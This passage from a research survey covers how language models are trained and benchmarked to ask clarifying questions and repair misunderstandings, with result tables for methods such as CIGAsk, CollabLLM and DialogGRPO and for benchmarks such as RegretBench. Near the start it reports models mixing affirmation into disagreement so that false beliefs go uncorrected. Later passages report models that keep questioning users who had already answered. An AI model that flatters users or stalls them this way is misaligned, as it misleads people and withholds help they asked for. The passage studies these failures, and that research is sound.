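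A good reply might begin, "Sorry, I took Sam to be your landlord. Here's a message to Sam as your flatmate." It could then add, "But if you're on the lease, you normally owe rent until the tenancy ends or the landlord releases you, even after you move out. If you and Sam are joint tenants, the landlord may be able to ask Sam for your share."

The apology covers only the misreading, so the user is unlikely to think the assistant also agrees about the rent. Starting with "You're absolutely right" would make it less clear what the assistant agrees with. *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026) found that models tend to disagree indirectly and mix in affirmation, and its experiment with 300 people suggests that such ambiguity may leave false beliefs uncorrected.

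Knowing who Sam is also lets the assistant see that the mistake about rent could leave Sam with a large bill, which the user wanted to avoid. An assistant that accepted the whole message would write to the right person but give advice likely to upset them, while one that rejected the whole message would keep writing to the landlord.

If the user then repeats that the rent stops when they leave, they have given no new evidence, so the assistant should recheck its answer and keep it if it still holds. If they write that the landlord has agreed to take them off the lease that day, the assistant should change its answer. If they write only "No, that's wrong," they could be objecting to the message to Sam or to the point about rent, so the assistant should ask which.

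## Training methods that teach models to ask and repair

Ratings of single replies tend to favour an immediate answer over a question, so several newer training methods reward a question based on what happens after the user answers it. Models trained this way ask questions far more often, in some cases with few unnecessary ones. The methods do much less to teach repair, because most of them end the training conversation as soon as the model answers, which is when a real user would discover that the model had misunderstood.

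### Judging a question by its result

Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024) changed what preference labels measure in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*. They used NQ-Open and AmbigQA, two collections of real Google searches in which some questions have several accepted answers, and treated each accepted answer as the one a different user wants. For example, a question about "football" may have one answer for a user who means soccer and another for a user who means American football.

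To score a clarifying question, they had a simulated user reply on behalf of each of these users, let the model answer, and counted how many users got the answer they expected:

score = users who end up with their expected answer / all users

They scored direct answers the same way and broke ties in favour of the direct answer, so a question is worth asking only if it satisfies more users than a direct answer would. If seven in ten people who send the lease question mean their landlord, the letter scores 0.7, while "Who's Sam?" could score 1.

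The researchers then used direct preference optimisation (DPO), a common form of preference optimisation. Given a conversation *h*, a preferred reply *a* and a rejected reply *b*, DPO adjusts the model to increase:

log σ(*β* × [log(π(*a* | *h*) / π₀(*a* | *h*)) − log(π(*b* | *h*) / π₀(*b* | *h*))])

Here π is the probability the model now assigns to a reply, π₀ is the probability it assigned before this training, σ is a function that rises from 0 to 1, and β sets how close the model must stay to its starting point. The value goes up when the preferred reply gains more probability than the rejected one.

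The table shows F1 scores, which compare the answers the model gave with the answers the users expected, on 1,960 test questions.

| Model's behaviour and training | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3 8B | Gemma 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers directly | 21.1 | 24.8 | 21.1 |
| Always asks, trained on example questions | 25.9 | 31.5 | 28.8 |
| Always asks, then DPO with ordinary single-reply preferences | 28.3 | 30.9 | 29.5 |
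| Always asks, then DPO with preferences based on the user's final answer | 32.8 | 36.5 | 33.9 |
| Chooses whether to ask, DPO with preferences based on the user's final answer | 24.3 | 29.1 | 24.6 |

Preferences based on looking one exchange ahead improved results by 4 to 6 points over ordinary preferences, but the best models asked a question every time. Models that could choose whether to ask did so in 56–61% of cases and lost most of the gain. They were also poor at choosing when to ask. The Llama 2 version's decisions matched human labels of ambiguity 53.7% of the time, compared with 52.1% for asking at random at the same rate.

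It is also unclear how much of the gain came from resolving ambiguity. With Llama 2, always asking a clarifying question raised F1 from 16.8 to 28.2 on ambiguous questions and from 25.4 to 38.3 on unambiguous ones. Zhang, Knox and Choi conclude that clarifying questions help models find correct answers in general. Another possible explanation is that the simulated user knew the answer. The researchers discarded replies that contained it, but a reply can still narrow the possibilities, for instance by confirming a decade. Someone who types a question into Google usually can't give that kind of hint.

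*STaR-GATE* (Andukuri, Fränken and colleagues, 2024), an earlier method, also selected questions by their results. The researchers gave one model an everyday task, such as recommending a wine for steak, and had another play a user with an invented personality. GPT-4, which could see the personality, wrote an ideal answer. The first model held ten conversations for each task and personality, asking up to three questions in each. The researchers kept the conversation that made the ideal answer most probable and trained the model on it. After two rounds, the model's answers beat the original model's on 72% of tasks.

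Training only on the questions made the model worse at answering, so the researchers also trained it on its own final answers. When they used GPT-4's ideal answers instead, the model began to make things up, presumably because those answers drew on personal details that had not come up in the conversation.

### Contrasting a question with an answer

A model trained only on conversations with clarifying questions can't learn when a question is unnecessary. *Learning to Clarify* (2025) addresses this with DPO pairs that contrast clarifying with answering, built from data in which only some turns need a question, according to Khebour and Krishnaswamy's *When to Ask, When to Answer* (2026).

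For the lease question, "Who's Sam?" would be preferred and the landlord letter rejected. For "How much notice must a tenant give?", a direct answer would be preferred and a question rejected. The two replies in each pair differ in whether they ask a question, so the training directly addresses when to ask but gives less guidance on what to ask. *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (Li, Wu and Meng, 2026) points out that the method does not score how much useful information each question brings in.

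### Looking further ahead

Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, extended the idea from single questions to whole tasks, such as writing an article. To value a reply, they simulate several ways the conversation could continue and average the results:

value of a reply = average of [*S* − min(*λ* × *T*, 1) + *J*]

*S* measures how well the finished work meets the user's goal. *T* is the amount of text the user has to read and write, and *λ* sets the penalty for it. *J* is a language model's rating, from 0 to 1, of how engaging the conversation is. In the main experiments, the researchers ran three simulations per reply and looked up to two turns ahead.

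GPT-4o-mini played the user. The researchers gave it a goal and told it to start with vague requests, put in little effort and make occasional mistakes. The goals came from 100 online articles, 600 programming problems and 200 hard maths problems. The researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B in several ways, and the table shows the version that kept practising with the simulated user during DPO. They compared it with the original model, both with and without a prompt that encouraged questions.

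| Measure | Original model | Prompted to ask | CollabLLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity to the target article (BLEU) | 32.2 | 35.0 | 36.8 |
| Programs that passed their tests | 9.3% | 11.0% | 13.0% |
| Maths problems solved | 11.0% | 12.5% | 16.5% |
| Interactivity out of 100, average of the three tasks | 37 | 47 | 68 |

Wu and colleagues report an 18.5% average improvement in task performance over the better baseline, but this is a relative figure. In maths, the trained model solved eight more problems out of 200 than the prompted one. The largest gain was in interactivity, which was also part of the reward.

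In one CollabLLM example, a simulated user wants a program that splits a text file into words. The original model also converts the text to lower case and removes common words, which the user didn't request. The user corrects these assumptions, but the final program is still wrong. CollabLLM asks about the user's preferences first and writes a program that passes every test. Because CollabLLM avoids the misreading, the example doesn't show whether it would handle a correction better than the original model.

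CollabLLM's tendency to ask carried over to a different task, but it also asked more often when the question was already clear. On Abg-CoQA, a set of questions about short stories, it asked for clarification on 53% of ambiguous questions, up from 16% for the original model, and on 28% of clear ones, up from 10%.

The researchers then had 201 people write a blog post, a piece of creative writing or a personal statement with one of the three versions. User satisfaction was 17.6% higher with CollabLLM, and people spent 10.4% less time than with the original model and 15.6% less than with the prompted one. About 57% rated their CollabLLM document 9 or 10 out of 10, compared with 39% for the original model.

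These results are encouraging, but the instructions favoured a model that asks questions. Participants were told to answer the assistant's questions and not to paste in all their notes at once. They also had to complete at least eight exchanges, so anyone who found the questions tiresome couldn't take a first draft and leave. Some still complained that CollabLLM asked for information they had already given. The prompted model also drew a complaint that it asked the same questions "over and over".

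### Crediting each question separately

A reward for the whole conversation gives the same credit to a useful question and a pointless one. Li, Wu and Meng's method, CIGAsk, adds a separate reward for each question the model asks. They developed it mainly on PACIFIC, a set of conversations about company accounts in which about 16% of the questions are ambiguous.

In one case, a user asks "What was the operating loss carryforward amount?" about a table with figures for 2018 and 2019. When one model asks "Could you provide more context?", the user replies only that the question is about the operating loss carryforward, and the model gives the wrong answer. CIGAsk asks which period the user means, the user says December 2019, and CIGAsk gives the correct figure of 73,260.

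To measure the difference between these questions, the researchers use a frozen copy of the model, which does not change during training. They compare how probable it finds the known answer with and without the user's reply:

information gain = log P(known answer | conversation with the reply) − log P(known answer | conversation without the reply)

Suppose the frozen model gives 73,260 a probability of 0.3 without the reply and 0.9 with it. The gain is log 3, or about 1.1. The method multiplies this by 0.3, so the question about the period gets a reward of 0.33. If the reply to the vague question leaves the probability at 0.3, that question gets no reward.

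This reward can only improve questions that the model already asks. A second reward therefore depends on whether people labelled the request as ambiguous.

| Request | The model asks | The model answers directly |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous | +0.3 | −0.3 |
| Clear | −0.3 | 0 |

The final answer receives a third reward, from 0 to 1, for how closely its words match the known answer. During training, the model attempts each conversation five times with GPT-4o as the simulated user. Training makes the better attempts in each group of five more likely, and credit for information goes specifically to the question that elicited it.

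The researchers removed each of the first two rewards in turn from a version based on Qwen2.5 7B. Answer scores run from 0 to 1.

| Rewards used, besides the final answer | Answer score | Answer score after asking | Asked when ambiguous | Asked when clear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Information gain and ambiguity bonus | 0.795 | 0.768 | 87% | 26% |
| Ambiguity bonus only | 0.744 | 0.700 | 76% | 17% |
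| Information gain only | 0.736 | 0.733 | 17% | 4% |
| Neither | 0.683 | 0.657 | 9% | 4% |

The ambiguity bonus made the model ask more questions. Without it, the model also asked worse questions, sometimes writing the user's reply itself instead of waiting for one.

The contribution of information gain is less certain. Changing the size of the bonus from 0.3 to 0.1 or 0.5 lowered the answer score to about 0.70, below the 0.736 that the model reached with no bonus. There is no obvious reason for a small bonus to be worse than none, and each figure comes from a single training run, so differences of about 0.05 may be partly chance. A test on a smaller model gives stronger support, because its score after asking fell almost to zero without the reward for information gain.

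Freezing the copy also seems to matter. When the model in training measured its own information gain, the answer score fell to 0.607 and the model asked about only 23% of ambiguous requests. The researchers attribute this to the measure shifting as the model changed, which made it an inconsistent guide.

Clear requests are so much more common than ambiguous ones in PACIFIC that, if the model asked questions on 26% of them, more than half of its questions must have been unnecessary. The problem depends on the starting model. A version based on Gemma 2 9B asked questions on 81% of ambiguous requests and only 3% of clear ones. On ordinary trivia, the Qwen version asked questions 5.6% of the time.

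### Working out good questions in advance

Running a simulated user throughout training is slow and expensive. In *Don't Guess, Ask Wisely*, Zhang, Bao and colleagues (2026) avoid this by exploring possible conversations before training. They started with 4,930 detailed requests that real people had sent to a commercial assistant and removed information from them. For example, "Help me summarize this article into five bullet points focusing on the economic implications" became "Help me work on this article". The researchers therefore knew exactly what each vague request left out.

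Their method is called DialogGRPO. At each point in a conversation, a strong model that can see the missing details proposes several questions, and a simulated user answers them. This produces a map of possible conversations. Each question on the map earns:

reward = *Q* + *α* × (number of missing details revealed, up to a limit)

*Q* is the average quality of the final answers that the question can lead to, minus a penalty for each turn. *α* sets how much the immediate gain counts. The model in training then learns from the map, giving more weight to questions that did better than the alternatives at the same point.

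The table compares versions of Qwen3.5 27B. Coverage is a score from 0 to 1 for how well the final answer matches the complete request, and both omissions and unsupported assumptions lower it. Vague requests have two figures, one for requests that obscured only the user's aim and one for requests that also left out details.

| Version | Asks when vague | Asks when complete | Coverage when vague | Coverage when complete |
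|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.6%, 2.0% | 1.6% | 0.49, 0.38 | 0.58 |
| Prompted to ask | 38.4%, 47.2% | 42.8% | 0.52, 0.50 | 0.59 |
| Trained to imitate the best conversations | 82.0%, 85.6% | 6.4% | 0.60, 0.63 | 0.71 |
| DialogGRPO | 88.4%, 91.2% | 5.2% | 0.64, 0.67 | 0.74 |

Prompting made Qwen ask about complete requests almost as often as vague ones, while training taught it to tell them apart. Like the original Qwen, other models without this training rarely asked about vague requests. GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro asked about at most 11% of them.

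Most of DialogGRPO's improvement came from imitating good conversations, and rewarding individual questions added a few more points. Some of the improvement in coverage did not come from asking. Coverage rose by 0.16 on complete requests, where the model rarely asked and had no missing details to recover, so training must also have changed how the model writes its answers. Coverage rose by about the same amount, 0.15, on requests that obscured only the aim, and by much more, 0.29, on requests with details removed.

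The model's task was also easier than spotting an ordinary ambiguous question. The researchers made the training and test requests in the same way, and a request like "Help me work on this article" is visibly incomplete. On the ambiguous questions in AmbigQA, the trained Qwen model asked for clarification only 16% of the time, and a trained Gemma model 34%. Both had started at 1%, so the skill does transfer, but they would probably still fail to ask about a question like the one about Sam much of the time.

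### Separating the decision from the wording

Khebour and Krishnaswamy turned shopping conversations into a game in which an assistant has to work out which item a customer means. If a shop has several jackets and the customer asks what size "that jacket" is, the assistant can ask about details such as price, brand or position before choosing. It scores 1 for a right choice and −1 for a wrong one, and loses 0.1 for each question, with a limit of three questions.

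In a simple form of the value-of-asking calculation, a guess with probability *p* of being right is worth 2*p* − 1, and a question that settles the matter is worth 0.9. The assistant should therefore ask unless it is more than 95% sure.

BACE uses a fixed model to write a candidate question and a candidate answer at each turn, and trains a separate component to choose between them. The component can use a running list of the items that still fit the customer's replies. This separation is meant to let training correct a bad decision to ask without changing how the model words its questions.

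| Method | Average reward on 2,483 test conversations |
|---|---|
| Untrained model, with no instructions about the game | 0.486 |
| Prompted to answer immediately | 0.584 |
| ArCHer, reinforcement learning with credit for each turn | 0.918 |
| GRPO, reinforcement learning with credit for the whole conversation | 0.926 |
| Imitating a program that knows which item the customer means | 0.938 |
| BACE | 0.940 |

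The untrained model did worse than one that never asked questions, because most of its questions were offers to add something to the basket. Training fixed this, and nearly all of the improvement came from imitation. The three reinforcement learning methods started from the imitation-trained model, and two of them made it worse. BACE was better than imitation at judging when to stop asking in the 48 hardest conversations, where it asked the right number of questions 83% of the time, compared with 67% for imitation. It took five to six times as much computing time as imitation, in addition to the imitation training itself.

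The game also shows the assistant when to ask, which is the most important decision for repair. When the customer's meaning is clear, the list of candidates contains one item, so the assistant only has to check whether the list has more than one. BACE learned this rule, which accounted for over 99% of its decisions. An assistant reading the lease question gets no such list, so it has to notice on its own that there are two Sams.

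In these studies, crediting individual questions produced modest gains at best. It added about 0.05 to CIGAsk's answer score and 0.04 to DialogGRPO's coverage, but ArCHer, which credits each turn, did slightly worse than GRPO, which doesn't. Good examples to imitate may matter more, although producing them requires knowing the user's real intention.

### Using what the user says

*Clarification Is Not Enough* (Su and Healey, 2026) provides further evidence that imitation can teach a model when to ask. Su and Healey trained two models on PACIFIC's example conversations without reinforcement learning. The trained Qwen2.5 7B asked for clarification on about 71% of ambiguous questions and about 1% of clear ones, which is arguably better judgement than CIGAsk showed with the same base model. After its own imitation stage, CIGAsk never asked, but that stage used only about 1,300 conversations.

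Su and Healey focus mainly on what happens after a model asks a question. GPT-4o played the user and supplied the missing information if the model's question matched the one in the dataset. GPT-4o also judged the final answers.

| Trained model | Asked when ambiguous | Right answer, when it asked | Right answer to a clear question, when it answered directly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 68% | 28% | 38% |
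| Qwen2.5 7B | 71% | 18% | 36% |

They conclude that the critical gap is in understanding and using the user's reply rather than in deciding whether to ask, but the figures support only a weaker claim. If a model asked the wrong question, the simulated user replied only "irrelevant", and the resulting failure counted against the model's 28% or 18% accuracy. The models were also poor at the accounting questions, answering only 36–38% correctly when nothing needed clarifying. If they had handled ambiguous questions as well as clear ones, Llama would have gained about 10 points and Qwen about 18, but most of their answers would still have been wrong.

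A cleaner test would give the model the user's clarified question in a single message and compare the results. Wang and colleagues' tests on company accounts came close, and models did far better when given the intended reading than when they had to ask for it. This gap is better evidence of a real bottleneck, though it also includes cases where the questions failed to uncover the right reading.

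Training Su and Healey's models on one extra invented exchange per conversation raised overall accuracy only slightly, from 34% to 38% for Llama and from 31% to 34% for Qwen. Further exchanges added at most a few points. The proportion of exchanges that contained a clarifying question made little difference. Training Llama on written reasons for asking or answering lowered its overall accuracy to 25%.

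CIGAsk rewards the final answer as well as the question, so it trains the model to use replies. Its score of 0.768 after asking is not directly comparable with Su and Healey's much lower results on the same dataset, because the score gives partial credit for overlapping words and includes the many clear requests that the model needlessly asked about.

### Why repair gets so little training

Asking a clarifying question and repairing a misunderstanding both require a model to revise its understanding based on what the user says. Repair is harder in one respect, because the model has already chosen an interpretation and may have written a lot based on it. A model that learns to use the reply to "Who's Sam?" doesn't necessarily learn to withdraw the landlord letter and fix the moving checklist.

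Five of the methods above give the model no practice at repairing a misunderstanding after it answers. In STaR-GATE, CIGAsk, DialogGRPO, BACE and the method of Zhang, Knox and Choi, the conversation ends when the model answers. A wrong answer gets a low score, but the simulated user can't correct it by saying, for example, "No, I mean my flatmate."

CollabLLM's simulated user can object, and the reward applies to every reply, including those that follow a correction, so the model may have learned some repair. Wu and colleagues don't measure this separately, and a model that asks more questions before answering will have fewer misreadings to repair during training.

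Few methods train models to repair misunderstandings, and those that do are narrow. Balaraman and colleagues trained a small model to rewrite a question after a correction, and Chiyah-Garcia and colleagues trained models to pick a different block after one. Training against contextual inertia teaches models to update a maths answer when the user changes a number. Methods that learn from real users' complaints use the complaint to improve the answer to the original request, so the model doesn't practise replying to the complaint itself. None of these methods trains a model to find its own misreading in an ordinary conversation and revise everything that depended on it.

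CollabLLM's approach could probably be adapted to teach repair. Training could begin after the landlord letter, with a simulated user who meant the flatmate, and the reward could depend on whether both the message and the checklist end up right. Some simulated users should name the misreading, and others should only hint at it, for example by mentioning that Sam is staying on. Others should object to something that was correct, so that the model doesn't learn to give in every time. Models will still need to learn repair even if they get better at asking, because even CIGAsk answered 13% of ambiguous requests without asking a question, and some misreadings arise from requests that look clear.

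### Users who always cooperate

Those five methods also make asking look more valuable than it is, because they end the conversation at the answer and leave users no chance to correct a wrong guess. A model trained this way may ask a question when a real user would have preferred a quick guess that they could correct.

The simulated users are also unusually helpful. Khebour and Krishnaswamy's simulated user always gives an exact answer. The one in *Don't Guess, Ask Wisely* reveals a missing detail whenever a question matches it, and Zhang, Bao and colleagues accept that their gains are therefore likely to be an upper bound. Real people ignore questions, answer a different one, or don't yet know what they want.

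Li, Wu and Meng show that a bad simulated user can weaken training. They retrained CIGAsk with two smaller models in place of GPT-4o as the simulated user. With a 7-billion-parameter model, the answer score hardly changed (0.783). With a 3-billion-parameter model, it fell to 0.677, and the trained model asked for clarification on only 46% of ambiguous requests. In a check of eight conversations, the smaller simulator replied in line with the user's intention only once. For instance, when asked which period the request covered, it named a whole year, although the intended period ran from the first quarter to the second.

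A model trained on unreliable replies from a simulated user apparently learns not to ask questions. That would make sense if real users were equally unreliable, but not if the fault lies with the simulator. Zhang, Knox and Choi used different simulators for training and testing, which guards against a model that works well with only one simulator, but doesn't help if all the simulated users are more patient than real ones.

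### Who decides what is ambiguous

CIGAsk's ambiguity bonus also depends on human labels, which vary with how people produce them. In NQ-Open, about 10% of the training questions and 42% of the development questions have more than one distinct answer, probably because more people answered each development question. AmbigQA's annotators, who deliberately looked for ambiguity, found it in about 56% of the questions they examined.

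An annotator who assumed that Sam was the landlord would label the lease question as clear. CIGAsk would then subtract 0.3 whenever the model asked who Sam was, which would teach the model to make the same assumption. Li, Wu and Meng warn that models trained this way may work less well for people whose phrasing differs from what the annotators were used to.

Labels can instead come from a model's own uncertainty. Zhang, Knox and Choi created one set of example questions from answers that people had marked as possible and another from the different answers Llama 2 gave when sampled repeatedly. Training on the second set worked slightly better for all three models. Li, Wu and Meng suggest a similar replacement for CIGAsk's labels but have not tested it. This method would still label the lease question as clear if the model treated Sam as the landlord in every sampled answer.

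## Measuring whether a model repairs misunderstandings

Many tests end too early to show whether training has taught a model to repair misunderstandings. RIFTS, for example, scores only the reply to an opening request, before the model has had a chance to repair a misunderstanding.

A test of repair has to run for several turns, because the misreading comes in one turn and the recovery in a later one. The testers have to know what the user meant, or they can't tell whether the model found out. Some conversations should only appear to need repair, or a model could score well by doubting everything. Each question the model asks should also lower its score, or it could do well by asking until there was nothing left to guess. None of the benchmarks below meets all of these conditions.

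### What different measures miss

One approach is to check whether the model gives the right type of reply. *NC-Bench* (Moore, An and colleagues, 2026) had seven models write the next line of short transcripts, including some in which the user had just said "No, I meant...". Another model then classified each line by type. Its classifications agreed closely with a human's (a kappa of 0.90), so the measurement is reliable, but it ignores the content of the reply. A confident new answer that still misunderstands the user could therefore pass. On the set that includes these corrections, a Qwen model with only 3 billion parameters scored 91%, compared with 85% for Claude Haiku 4.5.

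Task success is harder to fake, but automatic checks of it often don't match users' judgments. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, had 451 people play airline or shop customers while an AI agent handled their requests. The automatic check compared the final state of the company's database with the expected one. Users thought the agent had succeeded in 71% of the conversations that failed this check, and thought it had failed or only partly succeeded in 33% of those that passed. The users weren't always right, since a customer can't see a wrong entry in a database. But the check also doesn't distinguish a failure from a correct refusal to break company policy.

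The average number of turns a model needs to recover can be misleading if it includes only successful recoveries. Suppose one model fixes 20 misreadings out of 100, each in one turn. Another fixes the same 20 in one turn each and 60 more in three turns each. The second model is clearly better, but it averages 2.5 turns while the first averages 1. Abbaschian avoids this by defining recoverability as the chance of ending a misunderstanding within a set number of turns, which includes the failures.

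Users' judgments matter most, but users can't lower their ratings for a misreading they haven't noticed. Emotional conversations may have no checkable answer, in which case researchers use expert ratings.

### RegretBench

*One More Turn, Less Regret* (Ta, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) combines success and cost in a single score. Its benchmark, RegretBench, uses questions such as "Where is Fort Amsterdam located?", which could refer to several forts. For each question, it lists the hidden intents (here, one per fort) and the details that distinguish them, such as the country.

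The model being tested receives only the question. It can ask for clarification in its own words. The software matches each clarifying question to one of the stored details, or marks it as unsupported if nothing matches. A simulated user with one of the hidden intents replies, and the software updates its estimate of which intents are still possible. The software can therefore track whether a clarifying question narrowed down the meaning or merely sounded sensible.

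Each conversation earns a reward:

*R* = *U* − *C* − *P*

*U* is 1 if the model settles on the right intent and 0 otherwise. *C* is a deduction for the amount of text the model writes. *P* is the sum of penalties for things like asking unsupported questions, asking again once the meaning is clear, and failing to answer within the five-question limit.

The researchers compare this reward with that of a reference policy, a planner that chooses its questions directly from the stored details:

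regret = reference policy's reward − model's reward

normalised regret = regret / (reference policy's reward − reward of the best immediate answer)

A normalised regret of 0 means the model did as well as the reference policy, and 1 means it did no better than answering immediately. For example, suppose Sam is equally likely to be the landlord or the flatmate, each question carries a penalty of 0.1, and each unnecessary question carries a further penalty of 0.1.

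| Behaviour | Success | Costs and penalties | Reward | Regret | Normalised regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asks who Sam is, then answers (reference) | 1 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |
| Answers immediately | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 1 |
| Asks two unnecessary questions as well | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 1 |
| Asks four unnecessary questions as well | 1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 2 |

The last two assistants always find the right Sam, but one is no better than guessing by this measure and the other is worse.

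Real models differed in much the same way. These are some of the results on factual questions, with a cooperative simulated user.

| Model | Success | Questions per conversation | Reward | Normalised regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 83.9% | 1.38 | 0.66 | 0.56 |
| GPT-4.1 | 79.3% | 1.20 | 0.66 | 0.58 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 79.5% | 2.14 | 0.44 | 0.97 |
| K2-Think V2 | 74.5% | 4.08 | −4.24 | 8.75 |
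| K2-V2 | 39.1% | 0.002 | 0.27 | 1.02 |

GPT-4.1 and Llama 4 Scout were right equally often, but Scout asked almost one more question per conversation and incurred over six times the penalties, so it did little better overall than if it had answered immediately. K2-Think V2 asked too many questions, averaging four of the five permitted, and wrote so much that the resulting penalties outweighed everything else. K2-V2 had the opposite problem and almost never asked.

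The ranking depends on how heavily the researchers chose to penalize text. Gemini was right in about five more conversations per hundred than GPT-4.1, but larger penalties cancelled the gain. Gemini's extra questions would be well worth asking if a wrong guess meant emailing notice to the landlord.

The regret figures also make the models' choice of questions look worse than it was. GPT-4.1's reward and regret add up to about 0.996, which is the reference policy's reward, so that policy must receive almost no penalty for its questions. About a third of GPT-4.1's regret is the penalty for the text it wrote.

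Tests with less cooperative users revealed differences between models that tests with a cooperative user did not. Qwen 3.5 Flash and Llama 4 Maverick had almost identical rewards (0.57 and 0.56) when the user was cooperative. When the user sometimes contradicted themselves, Qwen's reward fell to 0.40 and Llama's to 0.49. In a separate test on product searches, the best of three models had a normalised regret of 0.99, so it did barely better by asking questions than it would have by recommending a product immediately.

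RegretBench has no clear questions to serve as controls. Ta and colleagues also kept only questions that look ambiguous and have no dominant meaning. For example, they left out "What is Neymar known for?" because nearly everyone who asks means the footballer. They might also have left out the lease question, because it looks ordinary. The conversation ends when the model answers, so RegretBench measures how well a model avoids misreadings but not how well it repairs them.

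### Testing with missing words

Huang, Xu and colleagues (2026) did include matched controls in *Pardon?*. They tested seven models that take spoken input, using recordings paired with questions. In one recording, a speaker says "I like steak the most", and the question is what the speaker's favourite food is. The researchers made one version with noise over "steak", which makes the question unanswerable, and another with noise over an unimportant word, which leaves it answerable.

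*C* is the share of answerable questions that the model gets right. *R* is its average score on unanswerable ones, where it earns 1 for pointing out what is missing and asking for it, 0.5 for a general refusal such as "I don't know", and 0 for anything else. The overall score is the harmonic mean:

EAR = 2 × *C* × *R* / (*C* + *R*)

A harmonic mean is low if either score is low. Qwen2.5-Omni answered 77.3% of the answerable questions in one dataset but scored 1.0 out of 100 for repair. The ordinary average of these scores is 39, but their harmonic mean, the EAR score, is 2.

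| Model | Short conversational recordings: *C*, *R*, EAR | Longer, harder recordings: *C*, *R*, EAR |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 | 99.5, 63.0, 77.2 | 65.7, 11.2, 19.1 |
| GPT-4o | 91.5, 25.4, 39.8 | 43.8, 36.2, 39.6 |
| DeSTA2.5-Audio | 70.8, 14.2, 23.7 | 39.5, 27.7, 32.6 |

Most models did better when the noise covered more of the words around the answer, probably because the gap was more obvious. These models are old, but newer ones could have the same weakness when only one word is missing.

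Half marks for refusing are generous, because a model that answered 90% of the answerable questions and said "I don't know" to all the others would have an EAR score of 64, well above GPT-4o's, without ever asking anyone to repeat anything. The test also has only one turn, so it doesn't show whether a model could use the missing word once someone repeated it. A missing word is also easier to detect than a misreading, because a misread sentence seems complete.

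### Knowing when to stop asking

*ClarifyMT-Bench* (Luo, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tests whether models ask again after an unhelpful reply. It extends 1,020 ambiguous requests into 6,120 short dialogues, each with one of six kinds of simulated user. After the user replies to a first clarifying question, the model should answer if the user was precise or refused to say more, and ask again if the user was vague, off-topic, contradictory or factually wrong.

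| Model | Precise user | Vague user | User who refuses | Average over all six |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 36.8% | 94.8% | 35.6% | 74.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 48.7% | 95.5% | 14.5% | 72.4% |
| GPT-4.1 | 69.2% | 81.9% | 40.7% | 72.1% |
| o3 | 55.9% | 73.3% | 56.5% | 64.2% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 96.6% | 36.5% | 72.9% | 57.9% |

Luo and colleagues conclude that models answer too soon, which is true of the small Qwen model, but Claude and Gemini more often kept questioning users who had already answered or had asked them to proceed. The average score does not show this because four of the six kinds of user call for another question, so a model that always asked again would score 67%, ahead of o3.

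The dialogues in this part of the test are also fixed transcripts, so even a bad question from the model has no effect on what the user says next.

### Recovering after a wrong proposal

Drift-Bench++, from *Beyond Oracle Communication* (Zhang, Chao and colleagues, 2026), is the closest thing to a test of repair on a recent model. The researchers altered each request in shopping and customer-service tasks so that it no longer matched what the user wanted, for instance by removing a requirement or giving a wrong value. Two models had to agree on what had changed, and the researchers then ran the original and altered versions of each task to confirm that the change had the expected effect.

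The agent can ask questions or propose a solution. Either can use up the simulated user's limited patience, and a rejected proposal uses up more of it than a question does. Users also sometimes change their minds without saying so. The table shows how often agents running on DeepSeek V4 Pro gave users what they wanted.

| Agent | Online shopping | Retail service | Airline service |
|---|---|---|---|
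| Never asks | 52.5% | 49.9% | 46.6% |
| Uses a simple asking method | 54.8% | 67.6% | 55.3% |
| Uses the best method tested | 58.0% | 71.6% | 59.5% |

The researchers also grouped successes by whether the agent had drawn out everything the user left unsaid. A plain success rate would count a lucky guess the same as a real recovery. With the simple asking method, the shopping agent drew out everything and succeeded in only 19% of tasks, and it succeeded without doing so in 31%.

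The benchmark's measure of reaction speed can mislead because it averages only over successes. After users changed their minds, the shopping agent that never asked questions appeared to adapt about twice as fast as the one that asked questions, but it succeeded less often (46% against 49%).

Drift-Bench++ covers more than misreadings, since some of its users state the wrong requirement and others change their goals. It also doesn't report separately how well agents recover after a rejected proposal. But the mismatches it models are common in practice. Zhang and colleagues studied 16,596 real sessions with a commercial agent. Among the sessions on which two judges strictly agreed, 23.7% had a mismatch between request and intent.

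*UXBench Pro* tests newer models on real conversations that had gone wrong, with simulated users continuing each conversation for several turns. The assistants resolved the problem in 31% (Gemini 3.1 Pro) to 41% (DeepSeek V4 Pro) of cases, with Claude Opus 4.8 at 37% and GPT-5.5 at 34%. The problems included long-windedness and poor formatting as well as misreadings, and the figures depend on how realistic the simulated users were.

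### Simulated users are too easy to work with

Zhou and colleagues' study gives the best evidence on that question because people and 31 simulators did the same 165 tasks with the same GPT-5.2 agent. The agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with people and up to 77.8% with simulators.

The simulators were easier partly because they wrote fuller and more polite messages. Short messages made up 29% of people's turns but only 1% of GPT-4o's, while 15% of people's turns were polite, compared with 49% of GPT-4o's. People also complained more when something went wrong. A person might write "This is ridiculous", whereas simulators tended to quietly try another approach. This is a serious flaw in a test of repair, because complaints are part of what the model has to interpret.

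More capable models weren't reliably better at imitating users. Models fine-tuned to simulate people were no closer to real users overall, and when Zhou and colleagues told GPT-5 mini how real users behave, its imitation got worse overall. The human participants were also playing a role, so people with real problems might differ even more from simulated users.

A simulated user can also sound realistic without reacting realistically. In *UXBench Pro*, showing simulators examples of real users' messages made the simulators' wording more realistic for 11 of 12 models, but made their feedback, such as likes and complaints, more realistic for only 3 of 10.

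A bad simulator can also make a test too hard. The simulated users who never objected in the split-request test may have done this. So we can't correct simulated results by subtracting a standard amount. Zhou and colleagues recommend using simulators for broad comparisons, then having people repeat a smaller set of easy and hard tasks to check whether the ranking of agents holds.

### Judges that share the misreading

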